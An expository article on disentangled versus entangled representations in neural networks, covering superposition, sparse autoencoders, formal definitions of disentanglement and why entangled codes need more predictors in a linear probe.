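# Disentanglement of learned concepts, and why entangled representations need many predictors

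## Concepts, activations and the units used to read them

A neural network represents what it has extracted from an input as long lists of numbers. This representation is disentangled when each concept, such as the tense of a sentence or the position of an object in a picture, has its own number. It is entangled when single numbers mix several concepts, or when one concept spreads over many numbers. To find out whether a trained network encodes some property of its input, a researcher has to know which numbers to look at, and how many. An entangled representation can make this much harder, even when it holds the same information as a disentangled one.

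### Activations, neurons and readouts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, a token's state is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called the activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to one such vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole stack. Each layer also contains a small network called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In its simplest form, the MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are called neurons, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense.

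*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why those coordinates get a special name, using a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. If an invertible matrix M is applied to every embedding, and its inverse to the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate has changed its meaning. So there is no reason to expect one coordinate of an embedding to be more interpretable than any other direction in the same space. In the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on one coordinate at a time, which removes this freedom to change coordinates and makes it at least sensible to ask what a single neuron responds to. "Unit" is a broader term for any single coordinate of any representation.

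A concept here is a property that varies across inputs and that somebody wants to read from the network. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Theory papers call a concept a ground-truth factor. Interpretability papers often call it a "feature", but they also use that word for the learned unit that ought to match the concept, which makes it easy to forget that the match still has to be shown. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" and wrote with the last in mind, which is roughly that a feature is whatever a large enough network would give its own neuron. Using that definition comes close to assuming that networks become disentangled as they get larger.

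The standard tool for reading a concept is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the units:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here ŷ is the estimate of the concept, each wᵢ is the weight on unit xᵢ, and b is a constant. Researchers usually fit the weights on labelled examples and call the result a linear probe. For a yes-or-no concept, ŷ is a score that should rise with the probability that the concept is present. A predictor is a unit with a nonzero weight. Researchers keep the readout linear because a powerful nonlinear one could construct the concept from other information in the activations, so its success would be weak evidence about how the activations are laid out. The weights define a direction in the space of activation vectors, and the readout measures how far x extends along it.

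### Two concepts stored two ways

A small example shows how much can depend on layout alone. It has two independent concepts, tense (z₁, past or present) and sentiment (z₂, positive or negative). Each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so each has mean 0 and variance 1.

The first network has two units and stores one concept in each, so tense can be read from the first unit. The second network also has two units, but one stores the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the other stores the difference d = z₁ − z₂.

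| z₁ (tense) | z₂ (sentiment) | s | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Every row has a different pair (s, d), so the second network has lost nothing. A linear readout recovers both concepts exactly:

z₁ = (s + d)/2  and  z₂ = (s − d)/2

Each readout requires both units, though. Someone who looks only at s learns both concepts when s is 2 or −2, but learns nothing about tense in the two rows where s is 0, which come up half the time. Someone who looks only at d learns nothing about tense in the other two rows.

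The same holds for any two independent concepts with mean zero and equal variance v, whatever values they take. The best linear guess of z₁ from s alone is s/2, and its error is (z₁ − z₂)/2, which has variance v/2. A linear readout therefore misses half of the variance in tense until it adds the second unit. The covariance of s and d is the variance of z₁ minus the variance of z₂, which is zero because the variances are equal. The two units are therefore uncorrelated, so checking whether units correlate with each other would not reveal this entanglement.

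It helps to write the second layout as a sum of directions:

(s, d) = z₁ · (1, 1) + z₂ · (1, −1)

Tense and sentiment each have their own direction, and the two directions are at right angles to each other, but neither lines up with an individual unit.

### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Real neurons often mix concepts as s and d do, but to a greater degree. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, while a neuron with a single meaning is called monosemantic.

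Neurons can become polysemantic when the network has a direction for each concept but the directions do not coincide with neurons, as in the two-concept example. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case first among three ways it can happen in a network with room for all its concepts. Bricken and colleagues give another explanation, based on the training objective. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two inputs.

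A third explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is the one that shaped the field. Under this hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by storing them along directions that overlap slightly. For example, three concepts can be stored in a plane along unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and each can be read by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. When only the first concept is active, with value 1, the three projections are 1, −½ and −½. The negative values are interference, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, removes them. When the first two concepts are active, each with value 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU both concepts read at half their true value. When all three are active, each with value 1, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. The scheme works well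 if concepts are rarely active at the same time, and badly otherwise.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn such schemes. The input was a list of synthetic features, each one zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily. With five features, two dimensions and dense inputs, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser (more often zero), it stored more of them in overlapping directions, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways. A version without the ReLU did not do this at any level of sparsity. The experiment shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training on sparse data. It does not show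 whether superposition is common in large models, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Researchers now openly dispute the hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

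### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts are directions that do not line up with neurons, one can try to learn the directions. A set of learned directions is called a dictionary, and the aim is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The most common way to learn a dictionary is with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activations of the network under study while that network's weights stay fixed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of an SAE.

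The encoder comes first. It takes the activation vector x, of length n, multiplies it by a matrix E with m rows, adds a list of constants b, and applies a ReLU:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

The result f is a list of m non-negative numbers, called latents. There are normally many more latents than dimensions in x. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. They point out that recovering thousands of numbers from 512 is possible only because nearly all of the latents are supposed to be zero.

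The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

x̂ = Df + c

D is a matrix with one column per latent, and c is another list of constants. Each column is a direction in activation space, and its latent is the amount of that direction to add. In the two-concept example, a dictionary with columns along (1, 1) and (1, −1) would recover tense and sentiment from s and d, up to a shift and a change of scale.

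Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average over many activation vectors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and those of x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents (the L1 norm) and λ is a positive number that the researcher picks to set how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Halving every latent and doubling every column of D would halve the penalty without changing x̂. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) follows the standard practice for SAEs, which prevents this by holding every column of D to length 1.

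People usually want the penalty to produce a small number of active latents. That number, averaged over inputs, is called L0. The L1 penalty is an imperfect stand-in for L0 because it also penalizes the size of each active latent. Suppose x is a times one column of D, with a above λ/2, and only the corresponding latent f is active. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2, so the latent is too small by λ/2 whatever a is.

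Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the problem with a Top-K rule. Their encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, and it is trained on reconstruction error alone. This fixes L0 at k without a search for the right λ. But every token then gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated it is. The JumpReLU variant that He and colleagues used lets the number vary by token. It gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above the threshold unchanged, and penalises the count of active latents directly. Their dictionaries for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 targets of 80 and 160.

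In large dictionaries, many latents go dead, meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% were dead in some runs without countermeasures. With countermeasures, they trained 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 and only 7% were dead. The reconstructions still left out a good deal. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with these reconstructions, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

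The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents but has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that the autoencoder will do this best by finding the directions the network itself uses, but it can reach a very low loss without finding them. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space densely with latents, and would be "completely structure-less".

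### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary of entanglement predates the dictionaries. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) proposed that the success of learning algorithms depends on how much a representation can "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data. In a photograph, for example, light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact to produce every pixel, and a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They distinguished disentangling from the more familiar goal of invariance. An invariant representation discards whatever is irrelevant to the task. Since future tasks aren't known in advance, they thought it safer to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. They also praised distributed representations, in which many units take part in each concept and each unit takes part in many concepts,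 because these can distinguish exponentially more inputs than a scheme with one unit per cluster of inputs. They wanted representations to be both expressive and legible, although these goals conflict somewhat here.

For some years, the main response was to train new networks to be disentangled from the start. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes the leading methods as variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate its inputs, with training modified to encourage separation of the factors. Mueller and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers face a different task, because they study an existing network that somebody else chose how to train. Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to such a network in 2023, and large public collections of SAEs followed for the Gemma 2, Llama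 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Much of this work began at Anthropic, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team shifted over the past year from breaking models down into interpretable components towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

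## What it means for a representation to be disentangled

A definition of disentanglement has to settle which differences between the learned units and the true concepts do not matter. The strictest definition in common use ignores only order and scale. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, assume a ground-truth encoder f that turns each input x into a list of true concept values. They compare it with a learned encoder f̂ that turns the same input into an equally long list of units. The learned encoder is disentangled if

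f̂(x) = DP f(x) for every input x

Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the concepts, and D is an invertible diagonal matrix, which multiplies each concept by its own nonzero number. Every other encoder is entangled.

Theorists also use looser standards. One allows each unit to be any smooth invertible function of a single concept. Another allows any invertible linear map of all the concepts, sometimes with a constant added. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, call these sets of permitted changes equivalence classes. The table shows one member of each class for two graded concepts, z₁ and z₂. The last column is a matrix of slopes, where each row shows how fast one unit changes with z₁ and then with z₂.

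| Permitted change | Example code | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (3z₂, −2z₁) | (0, 3), (−2, 0) |
| One invertible function per concept | (z₁ + z₁³, exp z₂) | (1 + 3z₁², 0), (0, exp z₂) |
| Any invertible linear map | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) | (1, 1), (1, −1) |

Under the strict standard, the matrix of slopes is constant and has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. The nonlinear class has the same pattern of nonzero entries but lets their values vary with the input. The linear class requires constant entries but not this pattern, so neither class contains the other. For a concept with only two values, the nonlinear class adds almost nothing, because any invertible function of two values is a rescaling plus a constant.

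A representation in the linear class that fails the strict test is linearly entangled. This case matters in practice because many common training methods, including next-token prediction, determine a representation only up to an invertible linear map, according to earlier proofs that Lachapelle and colleagues cite. Joshi and colleagues measure linear entanglement by the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. A condition number of 1 doesn't always put a representation in the strict class, although they write that it does. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every vector by √2, so its condition number is 1, but it still mixes both concepts into both units.

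These standards assume as many units as concepts, but a dictionary has far more units. Joshi and colleagues therefore extend the definition so that an encoder identifies a set of concepts if some equally large set of its units matches them, whatever the remaining units do. A dictionary with one latent that matches tense passes this test for tense even if a hundred other latents partly encode it.

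### Mixing and spreading

A representation can fail the strict test through mixing, where one unit carries several concepts, or through spreading, where several units carry one concept. The sum-and-difference layout does both. Any invertible linear map from m concepts to m units that does one must also do the other. If no unit mixes concepts, each row of the matrix has exactly one nonzero entry, so there are m nonzero entries in all. Each of the m columns needs at least one, or a concept would be lost, so each column has exactly one and no concept spreads. The same argument with rows and columns swapped shows that if no concept spreads, no unit mixes.

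Outside that case, one failure can occur without the other. Suppose a representation has a single unit with the value 2z₁ + z₂, where z₁ (tense) and z₂ (sentiment) are each +1 or −1. The unit takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 for the four combinations. It mixes the two concepts, but neither is spread across units, because there is only one. The sign of the value gives the tense. Sentiment is positive at 3 and −1 and negative at 1 and −3, so the value determines sentiment, but no single threshold recovers it.

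In the code (z₁, z₁, z₂), where z₁ is tense, two units carry tense, but no unit mixes factors. This duplication is harmless because a readout can use either copy. Splitting a factor so that each unit holds only part of it is worse. Joshi and colleagues describe codes that store a factor z as sin z and cos z, so neither unit alone is enough to recover z.

Researchers disagree about whether spreading a concept across several parts of a code counts as entanglement. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) argue for two defining conditions of disentanglement. Modularity means that each part of the code depends on at most one concept, and explicitness means that the code determines every concept. Both are necessary, since an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input is modular but carries no information about the input,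 while a rotation of the concepts is explicit but not modular. A code with two copies of tense satisfies both conditions, so it counts as disentangled under their definition. However, Zhang and Sugiyama assume that the division of the code into parts is known in advance. Someone with 65,000 latents would first have to find out which ones belong together.

### Four properties that are not disentanglement

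Sparsity is easy to confuse with disentanglement because researchers train sparse autoencoders for sparsity and hope to get disentanglement as well. A dictionary can be sparse but entangled if it has four latents, one each for past positive, past negative, present positive and present negative sentences. Exactly one latent is active on any input, so L0 is 1, but every latent mixes tense with sentiment, and a readout for tense needs two of them. Conversely, the code (z₁, z₂) with values of +1 and −1 is perfectly disentangled but not sparse, because neither value is ever zero.

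Monosemanticity is a property of a single unit, and a representation can consist of monosemantic units without matching concepts one to one. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents in their sparse autoencoders were sensitive to only one of the four labelled concepts, but that the concepts were generally distributed over many latents.

Some authors define disentanglement through statistical independence. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) does so and also requires each independent factor to have its own latent coordinate. This requirement is needed because coordinates can be independent and still mix factors. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their sum and difference are also independent, although each depends on both z₁ and z₂.

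Disentanglement doesn't require independent units either. A strictly disentangled code may reorder and rescale the concepts, which leaves their correlations unchanged apart from sign, so when the concepts correlate, the units do too. A training objective that forces units to be independent then rules out the disentangled code. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) gives an example with two correlated sources, where this objective hurts predictions even on data like the training data, because at least one part of the code can no longer hold everything about its source. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) rejects independence as an assumption about realistic data, and later definitions don't require it. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) requires variables that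 are sufficient and minimal, which roughly means that each keeps everything about its factor and nothing else. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observed data, and this action doesn't depend on how the factors are correlated.

Orthogonality describes the angles between directions, and directions can be orthogonal even when each one mixes concepts, as in the sum-and-difference layout. Larger subspaces can also be nearly orthogonal and still entangled. Several studies of speech models found that the subspace for speaker identity is almost orthogonal to the one for phones, the individual speech sounds. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used the same estimation method on the speech model HuBERT. A classifier restricted to the speaker subspace still identified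 the phone 61% of the time, compared with 8% for always guessing the most common one.

### Subspaces instead of units

Naowarat and colleagues do not ask for one unit per concept. They look for a concept subspace, meaning all the vectors that a chosen set of directions can build, and ask two things about it. One is containment: whether the subspace holds all the information about its concept, with none left outside. The other is disentanglement from a second concept. They measure each with a pair of linear classifiers:

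- Retention is the accuracy of reading the concept inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of reading it from what remains after removing the subspace. Good containment means high retention and low leakage.
- Purity is the error rate for the second concept inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate for that concept after removing the subspace. Good disentanglement means high purity and low interference.

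The best and worst possible values come from a classifier on the full activations and from always guessing the commonest class.

Their text example uses short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The language model BERT turns each biography into a vector. The researchers estimated the subspaces with several methods and closely compared two of them, multinomial logistic regression (MLR) and LEACE. MLR is an ordinary linear classifier whose weight vectors span the subspace. LEACE comes from research on erasing concepts and identifies the part of the activations that covaries with the labels. All values are percentages.

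| Measure | Gender: MLR | Gender: LEACE | Gender: best case | Profession: MLR | Profession: LEACE | Profession: best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Leakage | 98.7 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 63.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Purity | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 46.5 |
| Interference | 25.5 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 15.1 | 0.9 |

(Retention can slightly exceed the full-space figure because classifiers with fewer inputs overfit less.)

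With either method, the gender subspace is disentangled from profession. A classifier can't read profession from it, and removing it barely affects how well a classifier reads profession from the rest of the representation. The profession subspace is not disentangled from gender, because a classifier can read gender from it with 73% or 87% accuracy, depending on the method, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to size. The gender subspace is a single line, which has little room to separate 28 professions, whereas a subspace large enough to separate them can easily include some of the gender direction.

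The choice of error rate probably contributes as well. If most people in a profession are women, any subspace that identifies the profession also helps to predict gender, no matter how cleanly the network separates the two. Knowing someone's gender also changes the odds of each profession, but it lowers the error rate only if it changes which profession is most likely. Naowarat and colleagues warn that good scores may be impossible when the concepts depend on each other.

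The two methods also find different subspaces for gender. Gender is almost perfectly readable from either one, but a classifier still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy after the MLR subspace is removed, compared with 58.6% after the LEACE subspace is removed. The activations evidently encode gender redundantly, so more than one subspace could be called the gender subspace. The geometry of a subspace chosen only for how well it retains a concept may therefore reflect the method as much as the network.

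Increasing containment can reduce disentanglement. Naowarat and colleagues fitted subspaces for speaker identity in HuBERT using 1,172 speakers and tested them on other people. Raising the dimension from 40 to 500 cut leakage from 39.7% to 6.9% but also cut purity from 89.0% to 30.2%, because the larger subspace captured nearly all the information about the speaker and a good deal of information about the phones.

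### Concepts as separate ways of changing

All of these definitions start from a given list of concepts. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the ways the world can change. Its example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change hue. Both the grid and the range of hues wrap around at the ends. Each kind of change alters one property and leaves the others alone. The reversible changes form a group G that is a direct product of subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ.

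Let w be a state of the world, g a change and f(w) the representation. The representation is disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets two conditions. Changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching change to the code:

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

The code must also split into subspaces so that the changes in Gᵢ affect only the i-th subspace. For a grid N squares wide, the code could represent horizontal position x as the pair (cos 2πx/N, sin 2πx/N). A step to the right then rotates this pair by 360/N degrees and leaves the pairs for vertical position and hue unchanged. Higgins and colleagues call this a linear disentangled representation because each change multiplies the code by a matrix.

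Under this definition, some concepts that seem distinct cannot be separated by any encoder. An object's rotations about three axes are an example. Turning the object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. Rotations about the three axes therefore do not form a direct product, and orientation has to stay together in one subspace.

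The definition also allows a subspace to have several dimensions and any choice of axes. In the sum-and-difference layout, switching the tense reverses the component along (1, 1) and leaves the component along (1, −1) unchanged, so the layout is disentangled in this sense. The same is true of any invertible linear mixture of concepts that can change separately. A "linearly entangled" representation is therefore disentangled when read by subspace, even though it is entangled when read unit by unit. The number of predictors depends on the axes, so only a definition tied to units can account for it.

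Zhang and Sugiyama show that the symmetry-based definition is a special case of their account of modularity. The definition has the same weakness as modularity alone, since an encoder that outputs a constant satisfies it.

### Weekdays, circuits and levels of detail

One number may not be enough to represent some concepts, such as the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days in order around a circle. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. A circle is a natural candidate because, under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

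An SAE tends to use many latents for such a circle because it describes a two-dimensional concept with a sparse code. Two latents could span the plane, but both would usually have to be active at once, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Engels and colleagues argue that the dictionary will instead learn many latents pointing to different parts of the circle. They used this to find the circles, by grouping latents with similar directions.

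To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave 49 problems, such as finding the day two days after Monday, to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which solved 31 and 29 of them. They then moved the point on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. It is less clear how common such features are. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on a measure of irreducibility, and the researchers could not explain why they found so few others that made sense.

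They also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, since "very early" and "very late" moved a day's point towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found something closer to seven separate states. Clock times shifted the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Nearly all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

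The model has a two-dimensional subspace for the day and a nearly orthogonal direction for the time. The intervention provides evidence for this beyond the angles. Engels and colleagues' definition does not require the circle to be continuous, so representing the weekday still takes two dimensions. Gupta and colleagues add that a concept with seven values may be especially likely to look discrete, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

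One could also describe the weekday as seven yes-or-no concepts, one per day. The same plane then mixes seven concepts in two dimensions, although the network has not changed.

Joshi and colleagues give a physical example of the same difficulty. A current I flows through a resistor with resistance R at temperature T, and the voltage is V. An instrument can measure each of the four quantities, but two laws connect them:

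V = IR  and  R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α is a property of the material. The four factors have only two degrees of freedom, so a code with the units (T, I) describes the circuit completely, as does one with (R, V). The second code is entangled if the true concepts are temperature and current, because V depends on both, while the first is entangled if they are resistance and voltage, because I = V/R. No code could give all four quantities subspaces that can be changed separately, since the voltage can't change while the current and resistance stay fixed.

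Levels of detail raise a milder version of the problem. On the grid of Higgins and colleagues, position can be one concept or two. If it is one, its subspace may have any axes. If it is two, horizontal and vertical movement each need a subspace of their own. The formal definition also permits lists that nobody would choose. Number six hues around a ring from 0 to 5. Whether the number is odd, and its remainder after division by three, together determine the hue, and each can change without the other. (Higgins and colleagues use a ring of four as their example, but it does not split like this. One step around it takes four repetitions to return to the start, while any combination of two independent two-way switches returns after two.)

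### Whether there are true concepts to recover

Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world determines a natural decomposition, which they expect an agent to discover by acting and noticing what stays the same. Gravity, for instance, would help it tell vertical from horizontal movement. On this view, splitting hue into oddness and a remainder is a mistake, even though it satisfies the mathematical conditions. They leave the criterion for naturalness to future work and allow that different tasks may benefit from different decompositions.

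By contrast, Lachapelle and colleagues say from the outset that their ground-truth encoder depends on the task and on "what the machine learning practitioner considers as interpretable". Joshi and colleagues say that the right level of description for the circuit depends on the later task and that nobody can determine it from the representation alone. An engineer who wants to prevent overheating would reasonably list different quantities from one who wants to match a power supply.

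The purpose-based answer fits the examples better, but it doesn't make every list of concepts equally good. Needing to separate rotations about three axes for a task doesn't make them separable, and the same is true of voltage, current and resistance. The way a trained network represents concepts also matters. Someone might have good reasons to treat the time of day as a position between two weekdays, but Llama-3.1-8B would still predict the hour from a different direction. The same experiments leave open the choice of whether to count its weekday as one concept or seven.

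## Why an entangled representation needs more predictors

In the sum-and-difference layout, a linear readout needs both units to recover tense, while a disentangled layout needs only one. Lachapelle and colleagues derive the general rule. Let z be the list of m true concept values for an input, and let u be the list of m units in the learned representation. They assume that the representation is an invertible linear mixture of the concepts:

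u = Lz

They also assume that the label depends on the input only through Wz, where W is a list of true weights, one per concept. In the simplest case the label is Wz plus random noise. Since z = L⁻¹u,

Wz = (WL⁻¹)u

The weights WL⁻¹ on the units therefore give the same predictions as the weights W on the concepts. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, and with unlimited data it arrives at WL⁻¹ (Proposition 2.4 in their paper). This is because WL⁻¹ reproduces the true distribution of labels, no readout has a higher expected log-likelihood than one that does so, and the proposition assumes that the best readout is unique.

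If the representation is disentangled, L only reorders and rescales the concepts. Its inverse does the same, so the ideal readout, WL⁻¹, has as many nonzero weights as W. If L mixes the concepts, the readout usually has more nonzero weights than W. For tense in the sum-and-difference layout, W is (1, 0) and WL⁻¹ is (½, ½).

When the task is to read a single concept zᵢ, W has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so WL⁻¹ is row i of L⁻¹. The number of predictors is the number of nonzero entries in that row.

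### Sixteen concepts spread evenly

The difference between the two kinds of code can be large. Suppose m independent concepts each have variance 1, and L is a rotation whose entries are all 1/√m or −1/√m. Such a matrix exists for m = 16. Each unit is then the sum of all sixteen concepts, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by 4.

Each unit then has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other units. Its correlation with any one concept is ¼ or −¼, so it explains 1/16 of that concept's variance. Because the units are uncorrelated, their contributions add up, and any k of the m units explain k/m of the variance. With 16 units, four explain 25% and eight explain half. Explaining at least 90% takes fifteen, whereas in the disentangled code a single unit explains all of the concept's variance.

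The 25% corresponds to a correlation of ½ between the concept and the best readout from four units. If the concepts are normally distributed, this readout matches the concept's sign two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

Few rotations spread concepts this evenly. For any rotation of independent, unit-variance concepts, the fraction of a concept's variance that the best k units explain is the sum of the k largest squared entries in its column of L. If two concepts are rotated by 10 degrees, one unit explains 97% of its concept's variance, although an exact readout needs both units. For a random rotation of 100 concepts, the best five units explain roughly 27% of a typical concept's variance, compared with 5% under an even spread, even though an exact readout has 100 nonzero weights in both cases. A count of predictors therefore means little unless the required accuracy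 is also given.

### Concepts that escape, and labels that get easier

In an entangled representation, some concepts can still need only one predictor. Suppose the two units are z₁ and z₁ + z₂. The representation is entangled because the second unit mixes both concepts, but the first unit alone predicts z₁. Predicting z₂ takes both units, because z₂ is the second unit minus the first.

Longer versions of this example show that the amount of mixing in the units is a poor guide to the number of predictors. Let unit i be the running total z₁ + … + zᵢ. The sixteenth unit mixes sixteen concepts, yet a readout can recover any concept from at most two units by subtracting one total from the next. Now let the first unit be z₁ and every later unit be the difference zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁. No unit mixes more than two concepts, but z₁₆ is the sum of all sixteen units, so an exact readout needs every one of them.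 (An approximate readout does much better here than under the even rotation. With independent concepts of equal variance, four units explain 80% of z₁₆.)

An entangled code can make a particular label easier to read. If the label is z₁ + z₂, the sum-and-difference layout needs one predictor and the disentangled layout needs two. Under the even rotation of sixteen concepts, the same label needs only eight units, because the weights for z₁ and z₂ cancel on the other eight. *Learning Fingerprints for Medical Time Series with Redundancy-Constrained Information Maximization* (2026) argues that a dense rotation turns a sparse set of weights into a dense one. This is true for single concepts, but a label that combines several can be an exception. Lachapelle and colleagues are more cautious, saying that L⁻¹ "might destroy the sparsity" of W.

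### When the extra predictors have a cost

Entanglement can force a readout to use many units without making its predictions worse. Proposition 2.2 in Lachapelle and colleagues' paper concerns a readout fitted by maximum likelihood with no restriction on its weights. For any weights V on the concepts, the weights VL⁻¹ on the units give identical predictions, and every set of weights on the units has a counterpart on the concepts. The same set of predictions is therefore available from the concepts and from the units, so fitting either readout to the same data gives the same predictions.

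This holds for both finite and unlimited datasets, as long as the best solution is unique, which in ordinary linear regression requires at least as many examples as units. An unrestricted linear probe is equally accurate on a disentangled code and on any linearly entangled version of it, so its accuracy is not evidence of disentanglement.

An entangled representation is at a disadvantage when the readout has to be sparse. Lachapelle and colleagues explain this by splitting a readout's error into two parts. Approximation error is how much worse the best permitted readout is than the best unrestricted one. Estimation error is the further loss from choosing among the permitted readouts with limited data.

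Limiting the number of predictors lowers estimation error for both codes because it leaves fewer ways to fit noise. The limit adds no approximation error for the disentangled code if it is at least the number of relevant concepts. For the entangled code, the ideal readout may need more predictors than the limit allows. With one predictor allowed and sixteen evenly spread concepts, the approximation error is 15/16 of the concept's variance.

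How much this matters depends on the number of samples. With 100 units and 25 examples, an unrestricted linear regression can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. If only five of the units are relevant, there are about 75 million possible sets, but 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. This is only a rough analogy for learning from noisy data, but formal results support the same conclusion. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) reports the classic result that, for logistic regression with an L1 penalty on the weights, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With a squared (L2) penalty, it grows at least linearly in the worst case.

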